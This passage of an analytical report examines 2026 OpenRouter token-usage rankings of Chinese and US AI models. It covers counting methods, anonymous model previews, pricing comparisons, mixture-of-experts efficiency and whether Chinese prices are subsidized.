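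A difference of 3.7 trillion tokens hardly affects the lead, but it can distort the growth rate. Liu reported that Chinese usage rose by 44.5 percent in the week of 23 to 29 November, which correctly compares ten models with ten. Using the earlier total of 111.16 trillion from Yicai's archive would give 49.3 percent.

Including the tenth-ranked model doesn't consistently favor either country. In the seven days to 9 September, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was tenth in OpenRouter's ranking, and including it raised the Chinese lead from 3.6:1 to 3.8:1. In the seven days to 15 September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was tenth, and including it lowered the lead from 2.9:1 to 2.6:1.

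Some journalists also merge versions of a model that OpenRouter ranks separately. In March, Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) counted the top nine models after combining the test and official versions of a Xiaomi model. Five of the nine were Chinese, and together they accounted for 7.36 trillion tokens.

Counting two versions of a model as one entry doesn't change their combined tokens, but it makes room in the list for the next model. For the seven days to 15 September, merging the two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash while keeping the list at nine models would have added Gemini 3.8 Flash and raised the US total from 20.8 to 23.2 trillion tokens.

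The effect could have been larger in July, when the free and paid versions of Tencent's Hy3 both made the list. Merging them would have moved the next model in the ranking into ninth place. If that was one of the two Claude models, with just under 1.76 trillion tokens, the US total would have risen to about 4.1 trillion and China's lead would have shrunk from 14.1:1 to about 8:1.

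## The weekly record and the model releases behind it

In the week of 1 December 2025, OpenRouter handled 6.18 trillion tokens. All nine listed models came from US companies (xAI, Anthropic and Google), as Liu reported a year later. By then the weekly total was about 40 times as large, and seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese.

The table shows usage for 14 weeks of that year, in trillions of tokens. A dash marks a figure that no report gave. The national totals for 6 to 12 April and the top model's figure for 16 to 22 November are calculated from the following week's growth rates.

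| Week | Platform total | Listed Chinese | Listed US | Most-used model | Consecutive weeks of Chinese lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1–7 Dec 2025 | 6.18 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Feb 2026 (exact week not given) | – | 5.16 | 2.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | First lead |
| 9–15 March | – | 4.69 | 3.29 | MiniMax M2.5 (1.75) | 2 |
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | Qwen3.6 Plus, free (4.6) | 5 |
| 6–12 April | – | 5.83 | 4.07 | – | 6 |
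| 13–19 April | 20.6 | 4.44 | 4.91 | – | 0 |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (3.69) | 6 |
| 13–19 July | 62.2 | 36.11 | 7.28 | Tencent Hy3, free (11.5) | 12 |
| 21–27 Sept | 146 | 62.22 | 14.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (19.6) | 22 |
| 28 Sept–4 Oct | 166 | 57.46 | 16.2 | Space Bunny Alpha (38.7) | 23 |
| 5–11 Oct | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (41) | 24 |
| 16–22 Nov | 210 | 114.86 | 19.21 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (65) | 30 |
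| 23–29 Nov | 252 | 165.94 | 18.27 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (100) | 31 |
| 30 Nov–6 Dec | 235 | 135.43 | 21.26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (85.9) | 32 |

### The first lead and the spring run

Chinese models first overtook US models in February 2026, with about 5.16 trillion tokens to 2.7 trillion, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026). MiniMax's M2.5 was the most-used model for five weeks from 9 February.

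Chinese models lost the lead before the month ended. In the week of 23 February, usage of M2.5 fell 37 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5 dropped off the list. Later figures and growth rates from National Business Daily imply that Chinese models processed only about 3.1 trillion tokens that week. On 9 March the newspaper reported that Chinese models had passed US models "again", so US models must have regained the lead in the meantime.

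A new run of Chinese leads began on 2 March, with about 4.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.6 trillion for US models. At first it depended heavily on free usage. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (Song, 2026) gives totals of 4.69 trillion and 3.29 trillion for the week of 9 March. The free version of Step 3.5 Flash, from the Shanghai company StepFun, made up 1.34 trillion of the Chinese total. Without it, the two countries would have been almost level.

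The gap then widened quickly. Lv (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro took first place in the week of 16 March. A week later, Chinese models totaled 9.86 trillion tokens and US models 3.01 trillion. Li (2026) attributed the surge in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* to OpenClaw, a program for running agents. Agents can explain why people used more tokens, but not why the listed Chinese models gained 34 percent that week while the listed US models gained less than 2 percent.

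Alibaba caused the largest jump. It released Qwen3.6 Plus on Thursday 2 April, and on Saturday the model processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a one-day record for OpenRouter. By the end of Sunday the free version had processed 4.6 trillion, according to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). A preview version processed another 1.64 trillion. Together the two made up 48 percent of that week's total for Chinese models.

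### The break in April

National Business Daily counted the week to 5 April as the fifth in a row in which Chinese models led. The run lasted one more week. Coinlive reported that the United States took the lead in the week of 13 to 19 April, with usage up 20.62 percent to 4.91 trillion tokens, while China's fell 23.77 percent to 4.44 trillion. These percentages imply that China led by about 5.8 trillion to 4.1 trillion in the week of 6 April.

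The United States was therefore ahead in the week of 13 April. China did not lead in the week of 20 April either, because the new run began on 27 April, as Song's count in June confirms. If Chinese models had led in those two weeks, the run reported in late September would have been 30 weeks long instead of 22.

Most of the drop in Chinese usage came before the US models took the lead. The Chinese total fell by 7.1 trillion tokens, or 55 percent, in the week of 6 April. By the following week neither version of Qwen3.6 Plus was on the list. The four Chinese models left on it were DeepSeek V3.2, MiMo-V2-Pro and two from MiniMax. Coinlive didn't explain the decline, but the most likely cause is the end of Alibaba's free offer.

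Much of this usage seems to have left OpenRouter instead of moving to other models there. The platform's total fell by 6.4 trillion tokens in two weeks, and the two Qwen versions had processed 6.24 trillion at their peak. US models gained about 0.8 trillion in the week they took the lead, but Chinese models would have stayed ahead if their total had held at the previous week's 5.83 trillion.

The US lead in April was less than 0.5 trillion tokens, while more than 11 trillion were in neither country's total, so it is as uncertain as many of the Chinese leads. The early Chinese leads are uncertain for the same reason. Even in the week to 5 April, the listed Chinese models had only 48 percent of the platform's tokens. The start date of the 22-week run is also based only on the leading models.

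### New models and a new run

Usage of several new Chinese models was growing when the second run began on 27 April. The name of DeepSeek's first version of V4 Flash includes the date 23 April. Song reported in June that Tencent's Hy3 preview had just left the top three for the first time in nearly two months, so it had entered at about the same time. Hy3 preview reached first place in the week of 11 May after its usage rose 210 percent. V4 Flash overtook it a week later and stayed first for at least five weeks.

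The 22-week lead did not depend on one developer. Models from Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek each held first place in July, and Tencent returned to it in early September. When one Chinese model lost users, others were usually growing fast enough to keep China's total well above the US total.

A new version could add usage without replacing the old one. 华侨网 reported that DeepSeek's finished version of V4 Flash, dated 31 July, ranked first in the week of 3 August with 8.83 trillion tokens, up 570 percent. Usage of the April version fell 19 percent, but it still ranked third. Their combined usage rose about 70 percent, so most of the new version's growth cannot have come from users of the old one.

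Other releases lost usage quickly. Song reported that usage of Tencent's Hy4 preview rose 379 percent in the week of 31 August, just after its release, which put it in first place. Usage reached 16.8 trillion tokens the following week, then fell for three weeks in a row to 6.5 trillion.

US releases also changed the ratio. After the week in July when Chinese models led 14.1 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna entered the list following a price cut, and the US total rose 87 percent in one week and 109 percent in the next. By 9 August the Chinese lead on the list had fallen to 3.7 to 1, although Chinese usage had risen slightly over the two weeks.

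### Anonymous previews

AI companies sometimes offer a model on OpenRouter under a code name before they announce it. Lian Ran (2026), in GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”*, identified three early versions previewed this way in early 2026: Pony Alpha (Z.ai's GLM-5), Hunter Alpha (Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro) and Elephant Alpha (Ling-2.6-flash, from the Chinese company Ant). OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have done the same.

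Lian says programmers abroad have heard of many Chinese AI companies but never tried their models. A mysterious name, free access and room for long inputs make them more likely to try one. They then test the model, discuss it and try to work out who made it, which is useful publicity.

These previews distort the national totals. While a Chinese model is anonymous, its tokens are missing from the Chinese total. When its developer claims it, or its users move to a model with a known developer, the total jumps even if usage has hardly changed.

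OpenRouter listed Hunter Alpha, a test version of a Xiaomi model, on 11 March, and it processed 0.67 trillion tokens by the end of that week. The published Chinese total of 4.69 trillion cannot have included it, because the three leading Chinese models accounted for 4.13 trillion, leaving only 0.56 trillion for all the others. Including Hunter Alpha would have raised the total to 5.36 trillion. A week later, Wallstreetcn did include it and reported that Chinese usage had risen by 56.9 percent. Compared with the corrected total, the rise was 37 percent.

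A much larger preview, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August. It was free, and by 23 August it had processed 11.6 trillion tokens, level with DeepSeek's leading model. OpenRouter's total rose by 18.1 trillion tokens that week, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026). Programmers who compared Ox Alpha's tokenizer and error messages with those of known models suspected that Z.ai had made it, but the company had not claimed it by 24 August.

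DoNews divided the top twenty models by country, rather than just the top nine or ten. It counted 44.5 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.8 trillion for US models, including those of developers based in both the United States and France. The ratio was about 2.3 to 1, or 2.8 to 1 if Ox Alpha was Chinese. This is one of the best available comparisons because it covers 81 percent of the platform's tokens.

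#### Who made Space Bunny Alpha

MiniMax made Space Bunny Alpha. Liu (2026) reported in *MiniMax即将发布新模型M3.1 Flash，官方认领Space Bunny* that on 19 October the company's official account posted a short video with the words "Welcome back, Space Bunny". Chen Ting (2026) wrote in *MiniMax认领Space Bunny，M3.1 Flash即将正式发布* that the model was an early version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax confirmed this when it announced M3.1 Flash, according to ifanr's *全网霸屏的神秘太空兔揭晓，来自MiniMax新模型* (2026), published the next morning.

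The published Chinese totals for late September and early October were therefore too low. The next table adds Space Bunny Alpha's usage to them, in trillions of tokens. Its usage for the week of 5 October is unknown, but it was below the fifth-placed model's 8.28 trillion.

| Week | Published Chinese total | Space Bunny Alpha | Corrected Chinese total | Published ratio to listed US | Corrected ratio | Corrected share of platform |
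|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 21–27 Sept | 62.22 | 13.9 | 76.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 52% |
| 28 Sept–4 Oct | 57.46 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 58% |
| 5–11 Oct | 86.74 | Under 8.28 | 86.7–95.0 | 4.6 | 4.6–5.0 | 50–55% |

The correction removes the doubt about the 22nd week because it shows that Chinese models made up more than half of the platform's total. The 5.4-to-1 ratio still excludes the unlisted models, so it probably overstates the lead.

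The correction also reverses the trend over the next two weeks. According to the published totals, Chinese usage fell by 8 percent and then rose by 51 percent. With Space Bunny Alpha included, it rose by 26 percent and then fell by 1 to 10 percent. The 51 percent increase Chu reported therefore came largely from how the newspaper counted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 15.4 trillion tokens in the same week, so many of Space Bunny Alpha's users may have switched to it.

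MiniMax says the preview, Space Bunny Alpha, processed more than 200 trillion tokens. OpenRouter handled at most about 61 trillion of them, counting 13.9 trillion in the model's first week and the 46.9 trillion that OpenRouter showed for the thirty days to late October. The rest presumably came through other services, such as the coding agent OpenCode, where the model also topped the daily ranking.

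### DeepSeek's share of the lead

During the autumn, the Chinese lead depended increasingly on DeepSeek. In the 22nd week, its V4.1 Flash processed 32 percent of the listed Chinese tokens. Two weeks later, the share was 47 percent. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that a new version, V4.1 Flash 1017, took first place in the week to 25 October with 33.6 trillion tokens. The "1017" stands for 17 October.

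Usage of this version roughly tripled over the next five weeks. In the week of 23 November it reached 100 trillion tokens, 40 percent of the platform's total and 60 percent of the listed Chinese total. It grew by about 35 trillion tokens that week, while the platform's total grew by 42 trillion.

Without DeepSeek's most-used model, China would still have led on the list. The other listed Chinese models had 65.9 trillion tokens, 3.6 times the US total. But the evidence for a lead on the whole platform would have been weaker, because those models processed only 43 percent of the platform's remaining tokens.

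The margin was smaller a week later. Based on the shares reported in the Securities Times, DeepSeek's two leading models accounted for about 99 trillion tokens. The other five listed Chinese models accounted for about 36 trillion, only 1.7 times the US total. Leaving DeepSeek out of the comparison is somewhat artificial, because if its models disappeared, some of its customers would switch to another Chinese model and others to an American one.

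Relying on a few models also makes the lead less stable. The listed Chinese total fell by 30.5 trillion tokens in that first week of December. DeepSeek's top model lost 14.1 trillion, and Tencent's Hy4 flash, released on 16 November, dropped from second place to fourth and must have lost about 13 trillion or more. Together, the two models account for about nine tenths of the decline. The US total rose by 16 percent that week, and the reported ratio of Chinese to US usage fell from 9.1 to 6.4.

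### Did free trials bring lasting use?

Tencent's Hy3 is the best evidence that a free trial can lead to paid use. Tencent released the model on 6 July with a temporary free version, which processed 11.5 trillion tokens in the week of 13 July. Song warned then that usage during a free period could not be treated as lasting. The free version left OpenRouter the following week, and its usage fell 85 percent to 1.76 trillion tokens. Song reported that usage of the paid version rose from less than 0.4 trillion to 3.94 trillion, putting it in third place.

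Paid use of Hy3 started at about a third of the free version's best week. It grew to 4.82 trillion tokens in the week of 27 July and 8.05 trillion in the week of 3 August, 70 percent of the free peak. Hy3 still ranked fourth in the week to 23 August and stayed on the list until mid-September, by which time Tencent had released the model's successor. Song argued that the trial had helped Tencent reach developers. This is plausible, but nobody has published how many paying customers had used the free version, and some would have come anyway.

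Qwen3.6 Plus is the clearest case of a temporary surge in usage. It rose further above its rivals than Hy3 did, but dropped off the list within two weeks. It briefly helped Chinese models as a group by making their early April lead look much larger than the paid models alone could have.

MiniMax kept only a small part of Space Bunny Alpha's usage. The finished model, M3.1 Flash, was near the top of the ranking in its first week, but by late November it was seventh, with less than 6.55 trillion tokens. That was at most 17 percent of the preview's best week, even though the platform had grown by half since then. Competition from DeepSeek is a likely reason. In MiniMax's own published results, M3.1 Flash completed 73.7 percent of the tasks in a software development test, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 completed 77 percent. MiniMax's model was slightly ahead in an office work test.

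Paid usage was the main source of the year's growth. OpenRouter's paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Total usage, free and paid, rose about 33-fold from the 6.4 trillion tokens that DoNews reported for early January, so paid usage grew faster than free usage.

EconoTimes did not give separate figures for the two countries, but a rough calculation suggests that customers paid for much of the Chinese usage. If customers paid for half of the tokens in early January, they paid for about 141 trillion in the week of 16 November. The listed Chinese models processed 114.9 trillion tokens that week, and all other models processed about 95 trillion. Even if customers paid for all 95 trillion, the listed Chinese models must have processed at least 46 trillion paid tokens,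 more than twice the total for the listed US models.

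## Prices and the cost of running the models

Most of the leading Chinese models are cheap for paying customers. How much cheaper they are than US models depends on which US model is used for comparison and how much of the text is repeated.

Providers charge separately for new input, cache reads and output. The table gives these prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of the agent job from the earlier example, which used 48,000 tokens of new input, 532,000 of cache reads and 10,000 of output.

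| Model | Date of price (2026) | New input | Cache reads | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | From 10 September | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 1.5 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | From 10 September | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 3.0 cents |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 30 November | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | From 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 3.2 cents |
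| Tencent Hy4 preview | 2 December | $0.834 | $0.042 | $2.501 | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | From 22 September | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 49.8 cents |

The DeepSeek prices come from *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, by the blogger deepakness. They did not change when DeepSeek updated the model in October, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The GLM price is the most common one on OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page, and the Hy4 price comes from OpenRouter's *Tencent* page. The Luna prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. Anthropic charges $0.20 for cache reads on Opus 5.5, which it describes as 5 percent of the input price, so new input costs $4. The Opus output price comes from CloudZero, which writes about cloud costs.

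The job costs 17 times as much on Opus 5.5 as on V4.1 Flash at its peak rate, and 34 times as much as on V4.1 Flash at its off-peak rate. But Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, costs about the same as the two Chinese Flash models at their usual rates, and Hy4 preview costs almost three times as much as Luna. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 25 percent extra for new input that they store in the cache. If they stored all the new input, the job would cost 3.5 cents on Luna and 55 cents on Opus.

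DeepSeek's price depends on the time of day. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defined peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. The normal working day in the United States is entirely off-peak, so an American company that buys directly from DeepSeek can pay about half as much for this job as it would on Luna.

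The repeated tokens make up 90 percent of the job's total, but DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its input price for them. At the 0.6 cents per million tokens that Yicai Global reported, the 532,000 repeated tokens cost about a third of a cent. On GLM 5.3 Flash they cost 1.6 cents, more than half the price of the job. DeepSeek therefore compares better on price in longer sessions. With 40 calls instead of 20, the job would cost 6.2 cents on V4.1 Flash at peak times and 7.9 cents on either GLM 5.3 Flash or Luna.

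These costs are based on every model using the same number of tokens, but a weaker model may need more attempts. Even if DeepSeek needed 40 calls for work that Opus completed in 20, it would still cost about an eighth as much.

Some published comparisons make the gap look much larger. In April, Yang (2026) wrote in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that DeepSeek V3.2 was more than 170 times cheaper than Claude Opus, using a price of $75 per million output tokens that applied only to older Opus models. In July, Yuqi Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, compared V4 Flash at $0.28 with Opus 4.8 at $25 and got a ratio of 89. Both comparisons use only output prices, although output is less than 2 percent of the tokens in the agent job, and both compare a cheap Chinese model with one of the most expensive American ones.

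### What customers actually pay

OpenRouter also publishes the average price customers pay at each provider. Weighting these prices by each provider's share of tokens gives an overall average. On 1 December, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page, customers paid about 2.4 cents per million input tokens for the September version of V4.1 Flash, counting new input and cache reads together. For GLM 5.3 Flash, they paid about 5.8 cents.

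Most of this difference comes from caching. In December, cache reads made up about 90 percent of the input for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the same share that Yicai reported in September. They made up about 94 percent for Hy4 preview but only 75 percent for GLM 5.3 Flash, because several of its larger hosts reused little text.

Customers do not always choose the cheapest host. About 10 percent of the tokens for GLM 5.3 Flash went to a host that charged 50 percent more than the usual list price. Some customers probably wanted faster or more reliable service, and others may not have compared prices.

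### Why the models are cheap to run

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Hy4 preview are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter used, so the amount of calculation depends mainly on the number of these "active" parameters, not on the model's total size.

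Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or 6.4 percent, for each token. GLM 5.3 Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion, or 5.6 percent, according to Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Hy4 preview uses 2.7 times as many parameters per token as GLM 5.3 Flash, and the agent job costs 3.1 times as much on it. V4.1 Flash uses a smaller share of its 552 billion parameters than either model, with 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

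A provider still has to keep all the experts in memory, even idle ones. This wastes memory with one user, but with thousands of simultaneous requests, most of the experts are in use. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore particularly suitable for busy services.

US companies also use the design. 华侨网, citing the Chinese edition of the Financial Times, reported that leading Chinese models typically activate up to about 10 percent of their parameters, while US models activate 15 to 30 percent. Chinese developers publish these figures, so they are easy to check. The figures for the leading US models are probably estimates, since OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep the size of their models secret.

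#### Memory for long conversations

A model also stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the KV cache so that it can refer back to earlier text. In the simplest design, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Both the memory and the computation grow with the length of the conversation, so long agent sessions can be expensive.

The newer Chinese models reduce this cost in several ways. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, V4.1 Flash combines a window of recent tokens with relevant parts selected from a compressed record of earlier text. GLM 5.3 Flash selects parts of the text in some layers and uses linear attention in others. Linear attention replaces the growing record with a running summary of fixed size.

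V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes of working memory per token, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. For the last call of the agent job, which has an input of 48,000 tokens, it needs about 43 megabytes, compared with roughly 170 for the previous model, V4 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash uses three quarters less of the fast memory next to the processor and seven eighths less disk storage. A provider can therefore keep many more paused sessions ready for their next request.

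These savings followed a large one in April. DeepSeek said that with a million-token input, V4-Pro needed about 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 did, according to 1011-a's *DeepSeek V4*, a summary of the company's announcement.

DeepSeek's September price cuts match the changes in the model's design fairly well. The price fell by 57 percent for cache reads, 32 percent for new input and 9 percent for output. Compared with V4 Flash, the new model has a much smaller cache and 38 percent fewer active parameters for input, but 23 percent more for output. This suggests that DeepSeek considers its costs when setting prices, but it doesn't show whether the prices cover those costs.

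Caching the 532,000 repeated tokens also saves the provider about 89 percent of the computation for the agent job on V4.1 Flash, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token and excluding the work of referring back to earlier text. The provider could therefore plausibly charge very little for repeated tokens without subsidizing them.

#### Competition among hosts

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash as an open-weight model, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported. On 23 November, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2026) page listed 29 companies that offered the September version. They included Google, CoreWeave, Together and Fireworks from the United States, and Alibaba and Baidu from China, but not DeepSeek, which was by then running the October version.

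These hosts sell the same model, so they compete on price, speed and reliability. Of the 33 standard listings on 1 December, nine matched or undercut DeepSeek's off-peak prices for both new input and output. Customers paid an average of about 76 cents per million output tokens, more than a third below DeepSeek's peak price.

华侨网 also attributes low Chinese prices to China's advantages in electricity and data centers. These may help DeepSeek and Tencent, but they can't explain why CoreWeave, a US company, offered V4.1 Flash for $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. The model's design and competition among hosts are better explanations, since they apply wherever the model runs.

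Open weights do not guarantee this competition. Tencent also released Hy4 preview for download, but only two hosts offered it in early December, at identical prices. An older version of OpenRouter's *Tencent* page listed six hosts, four of which charged the same price. Fewer companies may want to run such a large model when smaller ones are selling well.

### Whether the prices are subsidized

A survey by the Swiss bank UBS found that Chinese developers mostly earn gross margins of 20 to 40 percent and are not paying to boost adoption, Yicai Global reported in September. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, so a job that sells for 3 cents at these margins costs about 1.8 to 2.4 cents to run.

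Gross margins usually exclude the cost of research and of training new models, so a developer could earn 30 percent on every token and still lose money overall. The range also describes whole companies, so a developer could sell one model below cost and make up the loss on others.

Yuqi Cheng, writing for the consultancy Sinolytics, argues instead that Chinese developers sell models at a loss to win customers for their parent companies' cloud services, and that state support reduces the pressure to make a profit soon. She gives no cost figures. The argument fits Tencent and Alibaba, which have large cloud businesses, much better than DeepSeek, which has no parent company with a cloud business.

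The free versions do conflict with the UBS finding. When Tencent gave Hy3 away in July, presumably to attract users, someone still had to pay for the computers. Z.ai offered a smaller incentive, launching GLM 5.3 Flash at half price with free cache storage (Adi, 2026, *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing*). Such offers need not be very expensive, though. The 11.5 trillion tokens of Hy3's best free week would have sold for about $420,000 at the average prices customers paid for V4.1 Flash on 1 December, assuming the mix of tokens in the agent job. Nvidia, a US company, also gave away Nemotron 3 Ultra in July.

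DeepSeek also raised its prices. When V4 Flash launched in April, the programmer Simon Willison recorded prices of $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. In August DeepSeek announced increases to $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output off-peak, and twice as much at peak times. The reseller APIYI (2026) pointed out that the price of cache reads rose as much as fivefold. The cost of the agent job rose from 1.1 cents to 2.1 cents off-peak and 4.2 cents at peak times.

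DeepSeek charged more during Beijing's working hours, which suggests that it was short of computing capacity. The steep price increase might instead mean that the spring prices were too low to last, but a company willing to lose money for market share would have little reason to raise prices so much. Even after the September cuts, V4.1 Flash cost more than V4 Flash had in the spring.

The independent hosts provide the best evidence that current prices cover the cost of running the models. A company such as Together gains little from making DeepSeek popular, so it has no obvious reason to sell DeepSeek's model at a lasting loss. Some hosts were offering discounts of up to 50 percent in December and may well have been losing money on them, but it is much less likely that more than twenty hosts were losing money at their normal prices. Because the hosts did not pay to train the model, their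 prices don't show whether DeepSeek can recover that cost.

A subsidy of plausible size would not explain the price gap with Opus. Even if DeepSeek charged half of what it cost to run the agent job, the full cost would be about 6 cents at peak times, compared with the 50 cents Anthropic charges.

### OpenAI's price cut

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent on 30 July, less than three weeks after its general release. It cut the price of the middle model, Terra, by 20 percent and kept the price of the most powerful, Sol, the same. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often come months after a launch, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

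OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave greater efficiency as the reason. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20 percent, and had run experiments that made generating tokens more than 15 percent more efficient. Together these gains would lower costs by roughly 30 percent. OpenAI mentioned other improvements without giving figures, but it probably also accepted a much lower margin on Luna.

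The 80 percent cut was also less radical than it looks, because it brought Luna to almost the same price as an older, comparable model. OpenAI describes Luna as roughly equivalent to its earlier "nano" models, but launched it at about five times the price of GPT-5.4 nano, which costs $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.25 for output.

DeepSeek's price increase in August then brought the two companies' prices even closer. The next table gives the cost of the agent job in cents, assuming that OpenAI's cached input cost a tenth as much as new input before the cut, as it did afterward.

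| Period in 2026 | DeepSeek's Flash model, bought from DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10–29 July | 1.1 | 16.1 |
| 30 July to DeepSeek's August increase | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| August increase to 9 September | 2.1 off-peak, 4.2 peak | 3.2 |
| From 10 September | 1.5 off-peak, 3.0 peak | 3.2 |

Luna's usage rose quickly after the price cut. Song reported that Luna entered the list in the week of 27 July with 1.95 trillion tokens, up 456 percent, which implies about 0.35 trillion the week before. In the week of 7 to 13 September it led the list with 18.2 trillion, about 52 times its usage seven weeks earlier. This growth far more than offset the lower price. Luna was a new model and would have gained users anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that the cut was a major cause.

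That week Luna accounted for 84 percent of the US total. Without it, the listed Chinese models would have led by about 17 to 1 instead of 2.8 to 1. A week later the US total was only 14.2 trillion tokens, so Luna's usage had fallen by at least 4 trillion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September at lower prices than its predecessor, took first place with about 15.8 trillion.

Anthropic also reduced its prices. Opus 5.5 costs 20 percent less than Opus 5 for input and output and 60 percent less for cache reads, according to CloudZero. This made the agent job about a third cheaper, but it still costs far more on Opus 5.5 than on any other model in the comparison.

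### How far price explains the lead

Price clearly explains much of why Chinese models process more tokens than expensive US ones. The software company Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June and reported that its model costs fell by about 95 percent, or 20-fold, which is consistent with the gap between Opus and DeepSeek in the first table. Low prices also make more uses worthwhile, such as having an agent check its work several times. Measuring usage in tokens favors cheap models too, because a customer who spends equal amounts on V4.1 Flash and Opus 5.5 gets at least 17 times as many tokens from V4.1 Flash.

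Price does not explain the timing of the lead. DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, cost $0.42 per million output tokens, according to Yang, yet US models held all nine places on OpenRouter's list that month. The Chinese models that overtook them in 2026 must have offered something besides a low price, most likely better performance as agents.

DeepSeek's usage also grew without further cuts to its list price. The October version of V4.1 Flash had the same list price as the September version but did better in coding and agent tests, and its weekly usage roughly tripled in five weeks to 100 trillion tokens. Discounts at other hosts may have contributed. Luna's list price was similar, but the listed US models together processed only 18.3 trillion tokens that week.

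Hy4 preview was second in the week that Luna led, although its list price for the same job is almost three times Luna's. Unless Tencent was offering an unreported discount, many customers were willing to pay more for a Chinese model than for OpenAI's cheapest one. If customers had seen the models as interchangeable, they might all have switched to DeepSeek to save a cent or two per job.

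## Who uses Chinese models through OpenRouter

Reports from July 2026 put Chinese models ahead of American ones even among US companies on OpenRouter. Wallstreetcn, citing OpenRouter's data, reported that about 58 percent of these companies' tokens went to Chinese models, that this share had tripled since mid-January, and that DeepSeek had become the companies' most popular choice. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed a similar figure, roughly 60 percent, to Bloomberg. The share was 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025, but that number comes from a different set of figures, which CNBC published in early July and Quartz (2026) summarized.

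### How reliable the 58 percent is

CNBC's and Wallstreetcn's figures are hard to reconcile. CNBC reported that the Chinese share had been above 30 percent every week since 8 February and had peaked at 46 percent. Wallstreetcn reported that Chinese models passed US models in March and reached 63 percent in the first week of July. It also calls 58 percent a record, although 63 is higher, so that figure may be an average over several weeks.

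The share could have jumped at the start of July, but a difference in counting is at least as likely. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens for all OpenRouter users in the last week of June, 78 percent more than US models, which therefore processed about 14 trillion. OpenRouter's total for the week of 22 June was 46.7 trillion, which leaves about 7.7 trillion for models that Nikkei assigned to neither country. Chinese models thus had 54 percent of all tokens, but 64 percent of the tokens that went to Chinese or US models. If CNBC counted all tokens and the later reports counted only those that went to Chinese or US models, CNBC's peak of 46 percent would be about 55 percent by the later reports' method.

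It is also possible that someone applied a figure for the whole platform to US companies. In the week of 13 July, the listed Chinese models processed 58 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, though the match may be a coincidence. Both sets of figures support the weaker claim that US companies have sent a large share of their tokens to Chinese models since February, and probably around half by July.

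Neither Wallstreetcn nor eWeek explains how OpenRouter identifies a US company. If it uses billing addresses, which would be the obvious method, it would count all requests sent through an American coding assistant company's account as American, even if they came from programmers in many countries. It might not count a programmer at an American bank who pays with a personal card.

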